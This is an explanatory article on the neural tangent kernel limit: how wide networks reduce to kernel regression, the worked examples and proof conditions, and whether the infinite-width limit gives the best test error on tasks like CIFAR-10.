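# Does infinite width give a neural network its best test error? The neural tangent kernel limit and finite-width networks

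## Width, test error and what is being asked

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Its neurons are arranged in layers, and the number of neurons in a layer is that layer's width. If the width grows without bound and the weights shrink with it at a common rate, the trained network becomes kernel regression, a simpler method that predates deep learning and predicts by comparing a new input with stored training examples. The similarity of two inputs is given by the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which is the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at those inputs. Wider networks have often predicted better than narrow ones, which suggests that the infinite-width limit might predict best of all. That suggestion combines several different claims, and evidence for one is easy to mistake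 for evidence for another.

### Networks and their width

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the list of all the network's parameters. In the simplest design, the fully connected network, each neuron in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the input numbers, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The next layer does the same to the outputs of the first, and a final layer produces the prediction. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, defines depth as the number of hidden layers and width as the number of neurons in each.

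Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, slide small filters across the picture, applying the same few weights at every position. Each filter produces a map of responses, called a channel. Researchers generally measure the width of these networks by the number of channels, as Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) do in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*.

Most experiments on the subject use the CIFAR-10 image set or something made to resemble it. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes that do not overlap: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes it a list of 3,072 numbers. Random guessing gets 90% of the images wrong. The baseline convolutional network on Krizhevsky's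 page got 18% wrong, or 11% with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

A network's parameter count grows with its width. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) cropped CIFAR-10 images to 28 by 28 pixels and fed the resulting 2,352 numbers to a single hidden layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron has 2,352 incoming weights, one added constant and ten outgoing weights, one per class. That makes 2,363 parameters per neuron and, with ten more constants at the output, 1,209,866 in all. Doubling the width roughly doubles the count. When one hidden layer of width $w$ feeds another of the same width, there are $w^2$ connections between them, so the count grows much faster.

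### Training error, test error and overparameterisation

Training starts from random weights. A loss function scores how far the predictions lie from the correct labels, and gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ on the training examples:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \hat{\mathcal{L}}(\theta_t).$$

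The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice most people use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

The training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, define the goal as a low true risk, the probability of misclassifying a fresh example from the same source. Researchers can't compute the true risk because they don't know the distribution the images come from, so they estimate it by the test error, the share of mistakes on images held back from training. At an error rate of about 20%, a test set of 10,000 images gives this estimate a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two widths may well be chance.

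Generalising means doing well on new examples. Some writers, including Sterkenburg and colleagues, use the word to mean having a small gap between training error and true risk. When a network has no training error, the gap equals the risk, so the difference in usage doesn't matter.

That is the situation here. A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, and image networks usually do. Zhang and colleagues trained four on CIFAR-10 without augmentation or any penalty on large weights:

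| Network | Parameters | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 0% | 14.25% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 0% | 23.93% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 0% | 47.61% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 0% | 49.49% |

All four networks have at least 24 parameters per training image and fit the training labels perfectly, yet their test errors range from 14% to 49%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones, the same networks still fitted at least 99% of them but did no better than guessing on the test images. A perfect fit therefore does not show that a network has learned anything. It also does not require a million parameters. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can reproduce any $n$ numerical labels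 on inputs of $d$ numbers. For the cropped images, that is 102,352 weights.

Once a network is wide enough to fit the training set perfectly, a wider one cannot fit it any better. Many functions fit the 50,000 training images perfectly but differ on other images. If training runs to a perfect fit, width can therefore affect test error only by changing which of these functions training finds.

### Kernel regression

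A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. Kernel regression stores the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and predicts, for a new input $x$, a weighted sum of its similarities to them:

$$f(x) = \alpha_1 k(x,x_1) + \dots + \alpha_n k(x,x_n).$$

What remains is to choose the coefficients $\alpha_i$. Suppose the prediction at every training point should equal that point's label. Collect the similarities between training points in an $n \times n$ matrix $K$, with entries $K_{ij}=k(x_i,x_j)$, and the labels in a vector $y$. The requirement is then $K\alpha = y$, so $\alpha = K^{-1}y$ (when $K$ has an inverse), and

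$$f(x) = \big(k(x,x_1),\dots,k(x,x_n)\big)\,K^{-1}\,y.$$

The prediction for a new input is the vector of its similarities to the training points, times the inverse of the matrix of the training points' similarities to each other, times the vector of training labels.

Suppose there are two training images, a dog with label $+1$ and a horse with label $-1$. Each has similarity 1 to itself, and they have similarity 0.5 to each other. Solving the two equations gives coefficients of $2$ for the dog and $-2$ for the horse. A new image with similarity 0.8 to the dog and 0.6 to the horse gets $2(0.8)-2(0.6)=0.4$, which is positive, so it is classified as a dog. The inverse matrix prevents double counting. If the two images had been near-copies of the same dog, both labelled $+1$, each would have received a coefficient of about one half. For ten classes, one runs ten such regressions with the same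 $K$ and picks the class with the largest output.

A common variant replaces $K$ with $K+\delta I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\delta$ is a small positive number called the ridge. The prediction then no longer fits the labels exactly, which helps if some of them are wrong.

Test error depends heavily on the choice of $k$. Zhang and colleagues got 46% test error on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian kernel, for which similarity falls off with the distance between two images' pixel values. This was slightly better than either fully connected network in the table. When they first passed the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters, the error dropped to 17%, below that of their small AlexNet, even though this method trains no hidden layers.

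In these comparisons, the kernel is fixed before anyone looks at the data. Arora and colleagues consider only kernels defined without the training set, which excludes methods that tune the kernel on it or take their features from a neural network. A fixed kernel can still encode a lot of human knowledge, for instance that nearby pixels belong together, but the labels enter the formula only through $y$. If one person sorts the CIFAR-10 images into animals and vehicles and another sorts them by whether the background is blue, both must use the same matrix $K$, and two images that are similar under $k$ remain similar for both tasks. In a finite network, by contrast, the hidden layers can change in response to the labels. Experiments are needed to find out whether this lowers test error.

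### Three questions about width

Whether more width helps is a question about finite networks. Researchers can settle it for widths that fit in a computer's memory by training the same design with 64, 128 and then 1,024 channels and checking whether test error falls.

The infinite-width limit is best if no finite network has lower test error. If test error fell with every increase in width and converged to the error of the limit, the limit would be at least as good as any finite network. But no experiment covers every width, and an error curve that falls across all the measured widths may rise at larger ones. The limit could also be best without a steady fall, since the error could rise over some intermediate widths and then fall again.

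Whether the NTK limit is best is a narrower question still, because a network can have more than one infinite-width limit. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the limit depends on the parameterisation, the rule for how weight scales, output scale and learning rates change with width. If the final layer is scaled by one over the square root of the width, then in the limit the hidden layers hardly move during training, the kernel stays fixed, and the result is kernel regression with the NTK. If it is scaled by one over the width, the hidden layers keep adapting to the data however wide the network is. A finite network can therefore beat the NTK limit without showing that finite width is better than infinite width, and good results from a very wide network under the second scaling are not evidence for the NTK.

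### What "best" can mean

The simplest meaning is the lowest test error at one dataset size: train both methods on the same 50,000 images and count mistakes. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, distrust such comparisons, since the order of two methods can flip with the amount of data or with the training settings. They prefer to compare learning curves. For many methods the test error after $n$ examples follows a power law, roughly

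$$L(n) \approx c\,n^{-\beta},$$

and the data-scaling exponent $\beta$ measures how fast error falls as data accumulate. "Best" then means the largest exponent.

Which method is better can depend on which of these two meanings is used. For example, one method might have 20% error at 1,000 examples and an exponent of 0.2, while a rival has 25% error and an exponent of 0.3. The first method has lower error until about 9,300 examples, but at a million it has 5.0% error and the rival has 3.1%. Someone who tested both at 5,000 examples would pick the first method, which is the right choice if they only have 5,000 examples but the worse one with much more data.

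The exponent also has a theoretical interest that a single error rate lacks. Favero notes that if we know only that a task's correct answer changes no faster than the input does, $\beta$ may be no larger than one over the number of input dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and at $\beta = 1/3072$, halving the error would take $2^{3072}$ times as much data. Real methods do far better, so they exploit some structure in images, and a difference in exponent suggests that two methods exploit it differently. Measuring an exponent takes a wide range of dataset sizes, and CIFAR-10 is too small to provide one. Vyas and colleagues therefore used the dogs and horses from CIFAR-5m, a much larger collection of synthetic images made to look like CIFAR-10.

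A further meaning is the lowest error after every setting is tuned: learning rate, stopping time, ridge, penalties on large weights. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, write down what "wider is better" would say in this sense. Let $\mathcal{E}(n,w,h)$ be the expected test error at width $w$ with settings $h$. Then

$$\text{if } w' > w, \quad \min_h \mathcal{E}(n,w',h) < \min_h \mathcal{E}(n,w,h).$$

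The comparison uses the settings that suit each width. A theorem about this comparison for networks in general would be desirable, but the derivation covers the special case of a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights train.

Tuning can change test error considerably. Adding cropped copies of the images and a penalty on large weights reduced the test error of Zhang and colleagues' small AlexNet from 23.93% to 18.78% at the same width. If a study used such techniques for the network but not the kernel, that difference alone could decide which performed better, so Arora and colleagues hold that a proper comparison turns augmentation off for the finite network. Vyas and colleagues went further and trained networks and kernels with identical optimiser settings, so that all of them would share one limit as width grows. This isolates the effect of width better than tuning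 each method separately, but it doesn't show how well each method can perform at its best.

To state the question precisely, fix an architecture, a task such as CIFAR-10 and a number $n$ of training examples. Let $E_w(n)$ be the expected test error, over random training sets and random initial weights, of a tuned network of width $w$, where $w$ is large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Let $E_{\mathrm{NTK}}(n)$ be the expected test error of kernel regression with the infinite-width NTK of the same architecture, tuned with equal care. Is $E_{\mathrm{NTK}}(n) \le E_w(n)$ for every such $w$, and does that remain true as $n$ grows? If some finite width does better, is the NTK limit worse because its width is infinite, or because its parameterisation holds the kernel fixed?

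## What happens to a network as its width goes to infinity

Test error depends only on a network's outputs, so the derivation of the NTK limit begins by turning gradient descent's rule for updating the parameters into an equation for how the outputs change. This equation holds at any width and contains a matrix of gradient inner products. The matrix changes throughout training in an ordinary network but stays constant in the NTK limit.

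### Training as an equation for the outputs

Take $n$ training examples and the squared loss

$$\ell(\theta) = \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i;\theta) - y_i\big)^2,$$

and let the learning rate become infinitesimally small, so that the parameters move continuously downhill: $d\theta/dt = -\nabla_\theta \ell$. This idealisation of gradient descent has the name gradient flow. Write $u_i(t)$ for the network's output on training input $x_i$ at time $t$. Differentiating the loss gives

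$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_{j=1}^n (u_j - y_j)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta).$$

Each example pushes the parameters along its own gradient, with a strength equal to its current error. By the chain rule, the output on $x_i$ changes at the rate $\langle \nabla_\theta f(x_i), d\theta/dt\rangle$, and substituting the previous line gives

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\sum_{j=1}^n \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(x_i), \nabla_\theta f(x_j)\big\rangle (u_j - y_j), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{du}{dt} = -H(t)\,(u-y).$$

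The entry $H_{ij}$ measures how far a correction on example $j$ also moves the output on example $i$. If the gradients for two dog pictures point in nearly the same direction, fixing the error on one mostly fixes it on the other. If the gradients are perpendicular, training on one picture does not change the output on the other. The output on a test input $x$ follows the same kind of equation, with the entries of $H$ replaced by the inner products between the gradient at $x$ and the gradients at the training inputs.

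Apart from the tiny learning rate, nothing so far is an approximation. The equation is hard to solve because $H(t)$ depends on the parameters, which are themselves moving. Suppose, though, that $H$ were constant and invertible. The solution would then be

$$u(t) - y = e^{-Ht}\,(u(0) - y).$$

Along an eigenvector of $H$ (a direction that $H$ only stretches) with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the error decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Adding up all the pushes that a test point receives over an infinitely long training run gives

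$$f(x,\infty) = f(x,0) + \big(k(x,x_1),\dots,k(x,x_n)\big)\,H^{-1}\,\big(y - u(0)\big),$$

where $k$ is the gradient inner product. If the network's output is zero everywhere at the start, this is exactly the kernel regression formula, with $H$ in place of $K$. What remains is to show that $H$ stays constant.

### Why the kernel stops moving

A network with one hidden layer is enough to see the mechanism. Theorists often call it a two-layer network, since they count the output layer too. Give it width $w$ and an output factor of $1/\sqrt{w}$:

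$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{w}} \sum_{j=1}^{w} a_j\,\sigma(v_j\cdot x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, $v_j$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $j$, and $a_j$ is its outgoing weight. We draw every weight from the standard normal distribution. The input to $\sigma$, $h_j = v_j\cdot x$, is called the neuron's pre-activation. When $x$ has length 1, $h_j$ has a typical size of 1 at any width. The output is a sum of $w$ terms of order $1/\sqrt{w}$ with random signs. Most of them cancel, so the sum is of order 1.

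Under gradient flow the incoming weights of neuron $j$ obey

$$\frac{dv_j}{dt} = -\frac{a_j}{\sqrt{w}} \sum_{i=1}^n (u_i - y_i)\,\sigma'(v_j\cdot x_i)\,x_i.$$

For a fixed training set, the sum on the right starts at order 1 and shrinks as the errors shrink. The neuron's weights and pre-activation therefore each change by a total of order $1/\sqrt{w}$. The outgoing weights $a_j$ also change by order $1/\sqrt{w}$, for the same reason.

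Such a network still learns as $w$ grows, even though each pre-activation changes less. A change $\Delta_j$ in one pre-activation alters the output by about $a_j\sigma'(h_j)\Delta_j/\sqrt{w}$, which is of order $1/w$. Because $\Delta_j$ itself contains the factor $a_j$, this product contains $a_j^2$, which is never negative. The $w$ alterations therefore reinforce one another and add up to a change of order 1, whereas with random signs they would add up to only order $1/\sqrt{w}$. In a network with a million neurons, each pre-activation moves by roughly a thousandth, and the output still reaches the label.

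The kernel of this network is

$$k(x,x') = \frac1w \sum_{j=1}^w \Big[\sigma(h_j)\,\sigma(h'_j) + a_j^2\,\sigma'(h_j)\,\sigma'(h'_j)\;x\cdot x'\Big],$$

where $h'_j$ is the pre-activation for $x'$. The outgoing weights contribute the first term and the incoming weights the second. Since the kernel is an average over independently drawn neurons, the law of large numbers takes it to a fixed expected value at initialisation as $w$ grows. During training every ingredient of the average moves by order $1/\sqrt{w}$, so the average can't move by more than that order either. The ReLU needs a little extra care because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. But only neurons whose pre-activations start within about $1/\sqrt{w}$ of zero can cross over, and they make up a share of about $1/\sqrt{w}$ of the layer.

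The same facts have a geometric reading. If the parameter gradients hardly change, then the network is nearly a linear function of its parameters around the starting point $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0).$$

A network that is approximately linear in its weights can still be a very nonlinear function of the image. When this linear approximation holds throughout training, the network is in the kernel regime, also called lazy training. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) measured how much the weights and kernel changed in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. As the width $w$ grew, the relative change in the input and output weights fell as $1/\sqrt{w}$, and the relative change in the kernel fell roughly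 as $1/w$, faster than their theorem requires.

### A formula for the infinite NTK

For deeper networks the expected value follows from a recursion, one hidden layer at a time. It tracks two quantities for a pair of inputs: the covariance $\Sigma$ of the signals in a layer and a corresponding covariance $\dot\Sigma$ of the slopes. Start from $\Sigma^{(0)}(x,x') = x\cdot x'$. For layer $h$, let $(p,q)$ be a pair of normal random numbers with mean zero, variances $\Sigma^{(h-1)}(x,x)$ and $\Sigma^{(h-1)}(x',x')$, and covariance $\Sigma^{(h-1)}(x,x')$. Then

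$$\Sigma^{(h)}(x,x') = c\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(p)\sigma(q)], \qquad \dot\Sigma^{(h)}(x,x') = c\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(p)\sigma'(q)].$$

The constant $c$ keeps signals from growing or fading with depth, and equals 2 for the ReLU. Finally, set $\Theta^{(0)} = \Sigma^{(0)}$ and

$$\Theta^{(h)} = \Theta^{(h-1)}\,\dot\Sigma^{(h)} + \Sigma^{(h)}.$$

The kernel after the last of the $L$ hidden layers, $\Theta^{(L)}$, is the infinite NTK. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel and this recursion, in slightly different notation, in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They interpret the first summand as the learning done by all the layers below the last, and the second as the learning done by the last layer. For one hidden layer, the recursion gives $c$ times the expected value of the average above.

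The formula depends only on the two inputs, the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, so a computer can calculate an infinitely wide network's predictions without building or training any network. For convolutional networks, the recursion also sums over image patches, and Arora and colleagues made that version fast enough to run on all of CIFAR-10.

### A worked example

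With one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and inputs of length 1, the expectations have a closed form that depends only on the angle $\varphi$ between the inputs (in radians). They are $\Sigma^{(1)} = \big(\sin\varphi + (\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi\big)/\pi$ and $\dot\Sigma^{(1)} = (\pi-\varphi)/\pi$. Since $\Sigma^{(0)} = \cos\varphi$, the kernel is

$$\Theta(\varphi) = \frac{\sin\varphi + 2(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi}{\pi}.$$

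Let the training set consist of two perpendicular points in the plane, $x_1 = (1,0)$ with label $+1$ and $x_2 = (0,1)$ with label $-1$. The test point lies between them, 60 degrees from $x_1$ and 30 degrees from $x_2$. Each training point has similarity $\Theta(0) = 2$ to itself, and the two have similarity $1/\pi \approx 0.318$ to each other. The test point has similarity 0.942 to $x_1$ and 1.60 to $x_2$. So

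$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.318\\ 0.318 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.595\\-0.595\end{pmatrix},$$

and the prediction is $0.595 \times (0.942 - 1.603) \approx -0.39$. An infinitely wide network that starts with zero output and trains to convergence on these two points gives the test point a value of $-0.39$. The sign is that of the nearer training point.

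The matrix also determines how fast the network learns. Its eigenvalues are $2 - 0.318 = 1.682$, for the direction in which the two labels differ, and $2 + 0.318 = 2.318$, for the direction in which they agree. Here the labels differ, so the training errors shrink as $e^{-1.682t}$. If both labels were $+1$, the errors would shrink faster, as $e^{-2.318t}$.

### The conditions of the limit

Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the widths of a fully connected network go to infinity, its NTK converges at initialisation to the deterministic kernel and stays there during training. Their proof takes the widths to infinity one layer after another, covers a finite stretch of training time and, for the training result, assumes a smooth nonlinearity. This assumption excludes the ReLU, although they doubted that it was necessary and used ReLU networks in their own experiments. In one experiment, the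 kernel grew noticeably over 200 training steps in networks of width 500 but hardly changed in networks of width 10,000.

Arora and colleagues replaced the infinite limit with a statement about large finite networks. Take a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers, all of width $w$, and multiply its output by a small number $\kappa$. Train it by gradient flow for an unlimited time. For any test input of length 1 and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the initial weights,

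$$\big|f_{\text{network}}(x) - f_{\text{NTK}}(x)\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

provided that $\kappa$ is small enough for that tolerance and that $w$ exceeds some polynomial in $n$, $L$, $1/\kappa$, $1/\lambda_0$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. Here $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite NTK's matrix on the training inputs. It comes close to zero when two inputs are nearly identical, and the required width then grows.

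A randomly initialised network does not output zero, and the solution for $f(x,\infty)$ shows that training corrects the initial function exactly only at the training points. Elsewhere, some of the initial function remains. The multiplier $\kappa$ reduces this remainder by shrinking the output. One can also remove it by creating the neurons in identical pairs with opposite outgoing weights, so that they cancel at the start, or by subtracting the initial function. Averaging the predictions over many initialisations also helps, since the remainder has mean zero. In the limit, an ensemble of infinitely many such networks predicts by kernel regression even if each network starts with a nonzero output.

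Real training takes finite steps, and each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error along an eigenvector by $1 - \eta\lambda$. Lee and colleagues proved that a wide network follows its linear approximation throughout training if the learning rate stays below the critical value

$$\eta_{\text{critical}} = \frac{2}{\lambda_{\min} + \lambda_{\max}},$$

where the two eigenvalues are the smallest and largest of the infinite NTK's matrix, and the smallest must be positive. In the worked example this is $2/(1.682+2.318) = 0.5$. At exactly that rate, both components of the error shrink to 16% of their size at every step, with one of them changing sign each time. Above $2/\lambda_{\max} \approx 0.86$, the error of the linear model can grow from step to step, so the argument that parameters barely move no longer applies.

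These learning rates assume the NTK parameterisation, in which the weights start with variance 1 and the network divides each layer's sum by the square root of the number of terms. In the standard parameterisation, which most software uses, the initial weights instead have variance one over the number of terms, and the sum is not divided. The two networks compute the same random functions at the start but respond differently to a step of gradient descent. Suppose a weight is $W = \omega/\sqrt{w}$ and training adjusts $\omega$. The gradient with respect to $\omega$ is $\sqrt{w}$ times smaller than the gradient with respect to $W$, and converting the step in $\omega$ into a step in $W$ divides it by $\sqrt{w}$ again. The same learning rate therefore moves $W$ only $1/w$ as far. Jacot and colleagues accordingly used a learning rate of 1.0 and compared the resulting behaviour to that of a standard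 network of width 100 with a rate of 0.01.

Lee and colleagues showed that the standard parameterisation leads to the same limit once the learning rate of each layer is rescaled in this way, so the two conventions are mostly interchangeable. But changing the output factor from $1/\sqrt{w}$ to $1/w$ leads to a different limit.

The equivalence with a fixed kernel also depends on the squared loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, no finite output brings the loss to zero, so the outputs keep growing as long as training continues. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) reports a small demonstration in which the kernel of a network of width 2,000, trained with cross-entropy on six points, drifted away from its starting value. At initialisation, the kernels of such networks did become more stable as width increased, as the theory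 predicts. Lee and colleagues found that networks trained with cross-entropy agreed well with their linear approximations for a time, but the error became much worse late in training if the two had already separated. For classification, the equivalence is safest when the network is trained to regress on the labels as numbers or when training stops early.

### Three kernels that are easy to confuse

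The empirical NTK is the matrix of gradient inner products of one network. It varies from one random initialisation to the next, and regression with it reproduces the training of that network's linear approximation. The infinite NTK is the fixed function it approaches as width grows. The difference between them matters at practical widths. Lee and colleagues found that the empirical kernel predicted a finite network's training more accurately than the infinite one, because the kernel's random deviation at initialisation is of order $1/\sqrt{w}$, while in their measurements training moved it by only about $1/w$. The infinite kernel is the better choice for measuring the performance of the limit itself. Arora and colleagues found that an approximation built from the gradients of a practically sized random network could lower accuracy by 5% even on the easy task of telling airplanes from cars.

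The third is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, which is $\Sigma^{(L)}$ in the recursion. As the width goes to infinity, the outputs of a randomly initialised network at any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution, and the NNGP kernel is its covariance. Regression with this kernel gives the average prediction of an infinitely wide Bayesian network, which treats the random initial networks as a prior and conditions on the training labels instead of running gradient descent. Training only the last layer, with the hidden layers frozen at their random values, gives the same average prediction.

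| Kernel | How to compute it | Depends on the random draw? | What regression with it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK | Gradients of one finite network | Yes | Training that network's linear approximation |
| Infinite NTK | Recursion for $\Theta$ | No | Average infinitely wide network with all layers trained |
| NNGP kernel | Recursion for $\Sigma$ | No | Average infinitely wide Bayesian network, or one with only its last layer trained |

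In the worked example, the NNGP kernel is 1 on the diagonal, 0.318 between the two training points, and 0.609 and 0.881 between them and the test point. It gives a prediction of $-0.40$, compared with $-0.39$ for the NTK. Two training points are too few to separate the methods much, but Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs followed the NTK formulas throughout training, while the Bayesian distribution was similar but noticeably different.

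### How wide is wide enough

A limit theorem is useful for a real network only if the network is near the limit, and proofs published in 2025 and 2026 bound the error at finite width. For one hidden layer, again the simplest case, *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) compares the distribution of a trained network's output at a test point, over random initialisations, with the normal distribution that the limit predicts. It measures the gap by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square difference achievable by pairing draws from the two distributions. For smooth, bounded nonlinearities, the squared distance is at most of order $\log w / w$, so the bound on the distance falls only slightly more slowly than $1/\sqrt{w}$. Increasing the width from 1,000 to 100,000 neurons makes this bound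 about eight times smaller.

Their bound also contains a term that grows with the eighth power of training time. This term stays negligible if training time grows no faster than some power of the width, but the result doesn't cover unlimited training. In a small check, they trained 10,000 networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256 on a single training point, and the distance fell with width roughly as a power law.

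Depth makes the requirements heavier. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, bounded the average squared gap between a deep network and regression by gradient descent with the infinite NTK. Leaving out logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac{C^L\, d\,(\eta T)^4}{w},$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $T$ the number of steps and $C$ a constant that depends on the nonlinearity. Training for twice as long requires sixteen times the width to keep the same guarantee, and each added layer multiplies the requirement by $C$. If the width is large enough, the network inherits the best possible learning rate that statisticians have proved for the kernel method. For a target function just smooth enough to belong to the kernel's own class of functions, and with no further assumption about the kernel, "large enough" means of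 order $n^{5/2}$. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that would be more than $5\times10^{11}$ neurons per layer, before counting the constants.

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote a convergence proof for two-layer networks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and then calculated the width the theorem requires for the smooth nonlinearity tanh. That width guarantees, with 99% probability, that the kernel stays close enough to its initial value for the training error to decay exponentially. The theorem requires between $2.5\times10^{15}$ and $5.4\times10^{15}$ neurons for 16 training examples in 8 dimensions, and between $1.0\times10^{16}$ and $5.5\times10^{16}$ for 32 examples in 16 dimensions. Only a few hundred million neurons are needed to make the initial kernel close enough to its expected value. The rest of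 the requirement comes from the proof's bound on how far the kernel can drift during training.

No one will train a network this wide, but the proofs show only that such widths are sufficient. Much smaller networks can behave almost as the limit predicts. Lee and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons on 256 CIFAR-10 images, and its outputs, individual weights and test loss all stayed close to those of its linear approximation. They saw similar agreement for a residual convolutional network (one with shortcut connections between layers) with 1,024 channels, trained on all 50,000 images. They kept the learning rates small and found that the discrepancy grows with the size of the dataset and shrinks with width. The width needed therefore depends on the amount of data and how the network is trained, and the proven bounds are far too pessimistic to determine it.

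How closely a network follows the NTK limit also depends on its depth. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, trained convolutional networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels to tell airplanes from frogs. The more layers a network had relative to its channels, the more its kernel generally changed direction during training. With small initial weights, the kernels of 256-channel networks were nearly deterministic at the start, varying little between random draws at any depth, but their change during training still grew tenfold as layers were added. Making a network ten times wider and ten times deeper therefore need not bring it any closer to the NTK limit, which keeps depth fixed as width grows.

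In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) asked whether the architectures then in use behaved as the limit predicts. They chose three areas where other researchers had drawn practical advice from the theory.

In optimisation, a network close to its linear approximation should suit natural gradient descent, a method that uses curvature information to take better steps. An existing guarantee of fast convergence requires the network's gradients to change very little within a certain distance of the starting parameters, so that a measure of instability stays at or below one half. Wenger and colleagues computed this measure for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 16 training points, the setting for which the guarantee was designed, and found that it was still above one half at a width of 10 million. The change in the gradients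 falls only as $w^{-1/6}$ in this setting, so halving it takes 64 times as many neurons. For a wide residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the measure exceeded the threshold by many orders of magnitude. The test is severe because it uses random displacements of the parameters and a condition that is sufficient for fast training but perhaps not necessary. A network could fail it and still stay near its linear approximation along the path that training takes.

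The group also tested algorithms that repeatedly choose between options while learning their rewards, so they must decide how much to explore. Setting the amount of exploration by NTK theory made the algorithms explore almost all the time, and they often did no better than random choice. Widening the networks from 100 to 1,024 neurons made no visible difference. A constant that the experimenters picked by trial worked much better.

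The most direct evidence comes from Wenger and colleagues' experiments on forgetting, the loss of accuracy on old tasks when a network trains on new ones. If training barely changes a wide network's weights, the network should forget less. On rotated handwritten digits, a network with one hidden layer did forget less as its width grew, and the relative change in its weights approached zero. Residual networks trained on a sequence of image-classification tasks also seemed to forget less with width, but only when the researchers stopped training early, before the networks had learned each task well. When they trained the networks to high accuracy, forgetting no longer declined with width, and the weights still changed a lot even at widths beyond those in common use, so these networks were not in the kernel regime. This conclusion applies to the architectures they tested. The experiments leave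 open whether much wider networks, or networks with a different parameterisation, would follow an infinite-width theory more closely.

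## The argument that the widest network should generalise best

The case for the NTK limit begins with networks that people can train and ends with one that nobody can build. Let $E_w(n)$ again be the expected test error of a network of width $w$ trained on $n$ examples. The argument runs:

1. Once a network is wide enough to fit its training data, making it wider lowers $E_w(n)$.
2. This improvement never reverses, however large the width.
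3. As the width goes to infinity, the network becomes kernel regression with the infinite NTK, and $E_w(n)$ approaches $E_{\mathrm{NTK}}(n)$.

Therefore no network that fits its training data has a lower test error than the NTK limit.

The conclusion follows because a quantity that never rises cannot settle above any of its earlier values, but the argument needs every premise. Premise 1 establishes the fall in error. Suppose test error is 20% at 64 channels, 18% at 256 and 17% at 1,024. If it then rises and levels off at 19%, premise 2 is false and the network with 256 channels has a lower error than the limit. If it keeps falling to 15%, but the weights scale with width so that the hidden layers can adapt, premise 3 is false. Infinite width is then best, but kernel regression with the NTK may still have a test error of 22%.

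### Double descent

Premise 1 conflicts with an old rule of statistics, which is that test error falls and then rises as a model gains parameters. A model with too few parameters can't fit the pattern in the data, while one with too many also fits the noise in its training sample. Networks follow this U-shaped curve only up to the interpolation threshold, the size at which they first fit the training data exactly. Test error peaks there and then falls again as the network grows, a pattern known as double descent.

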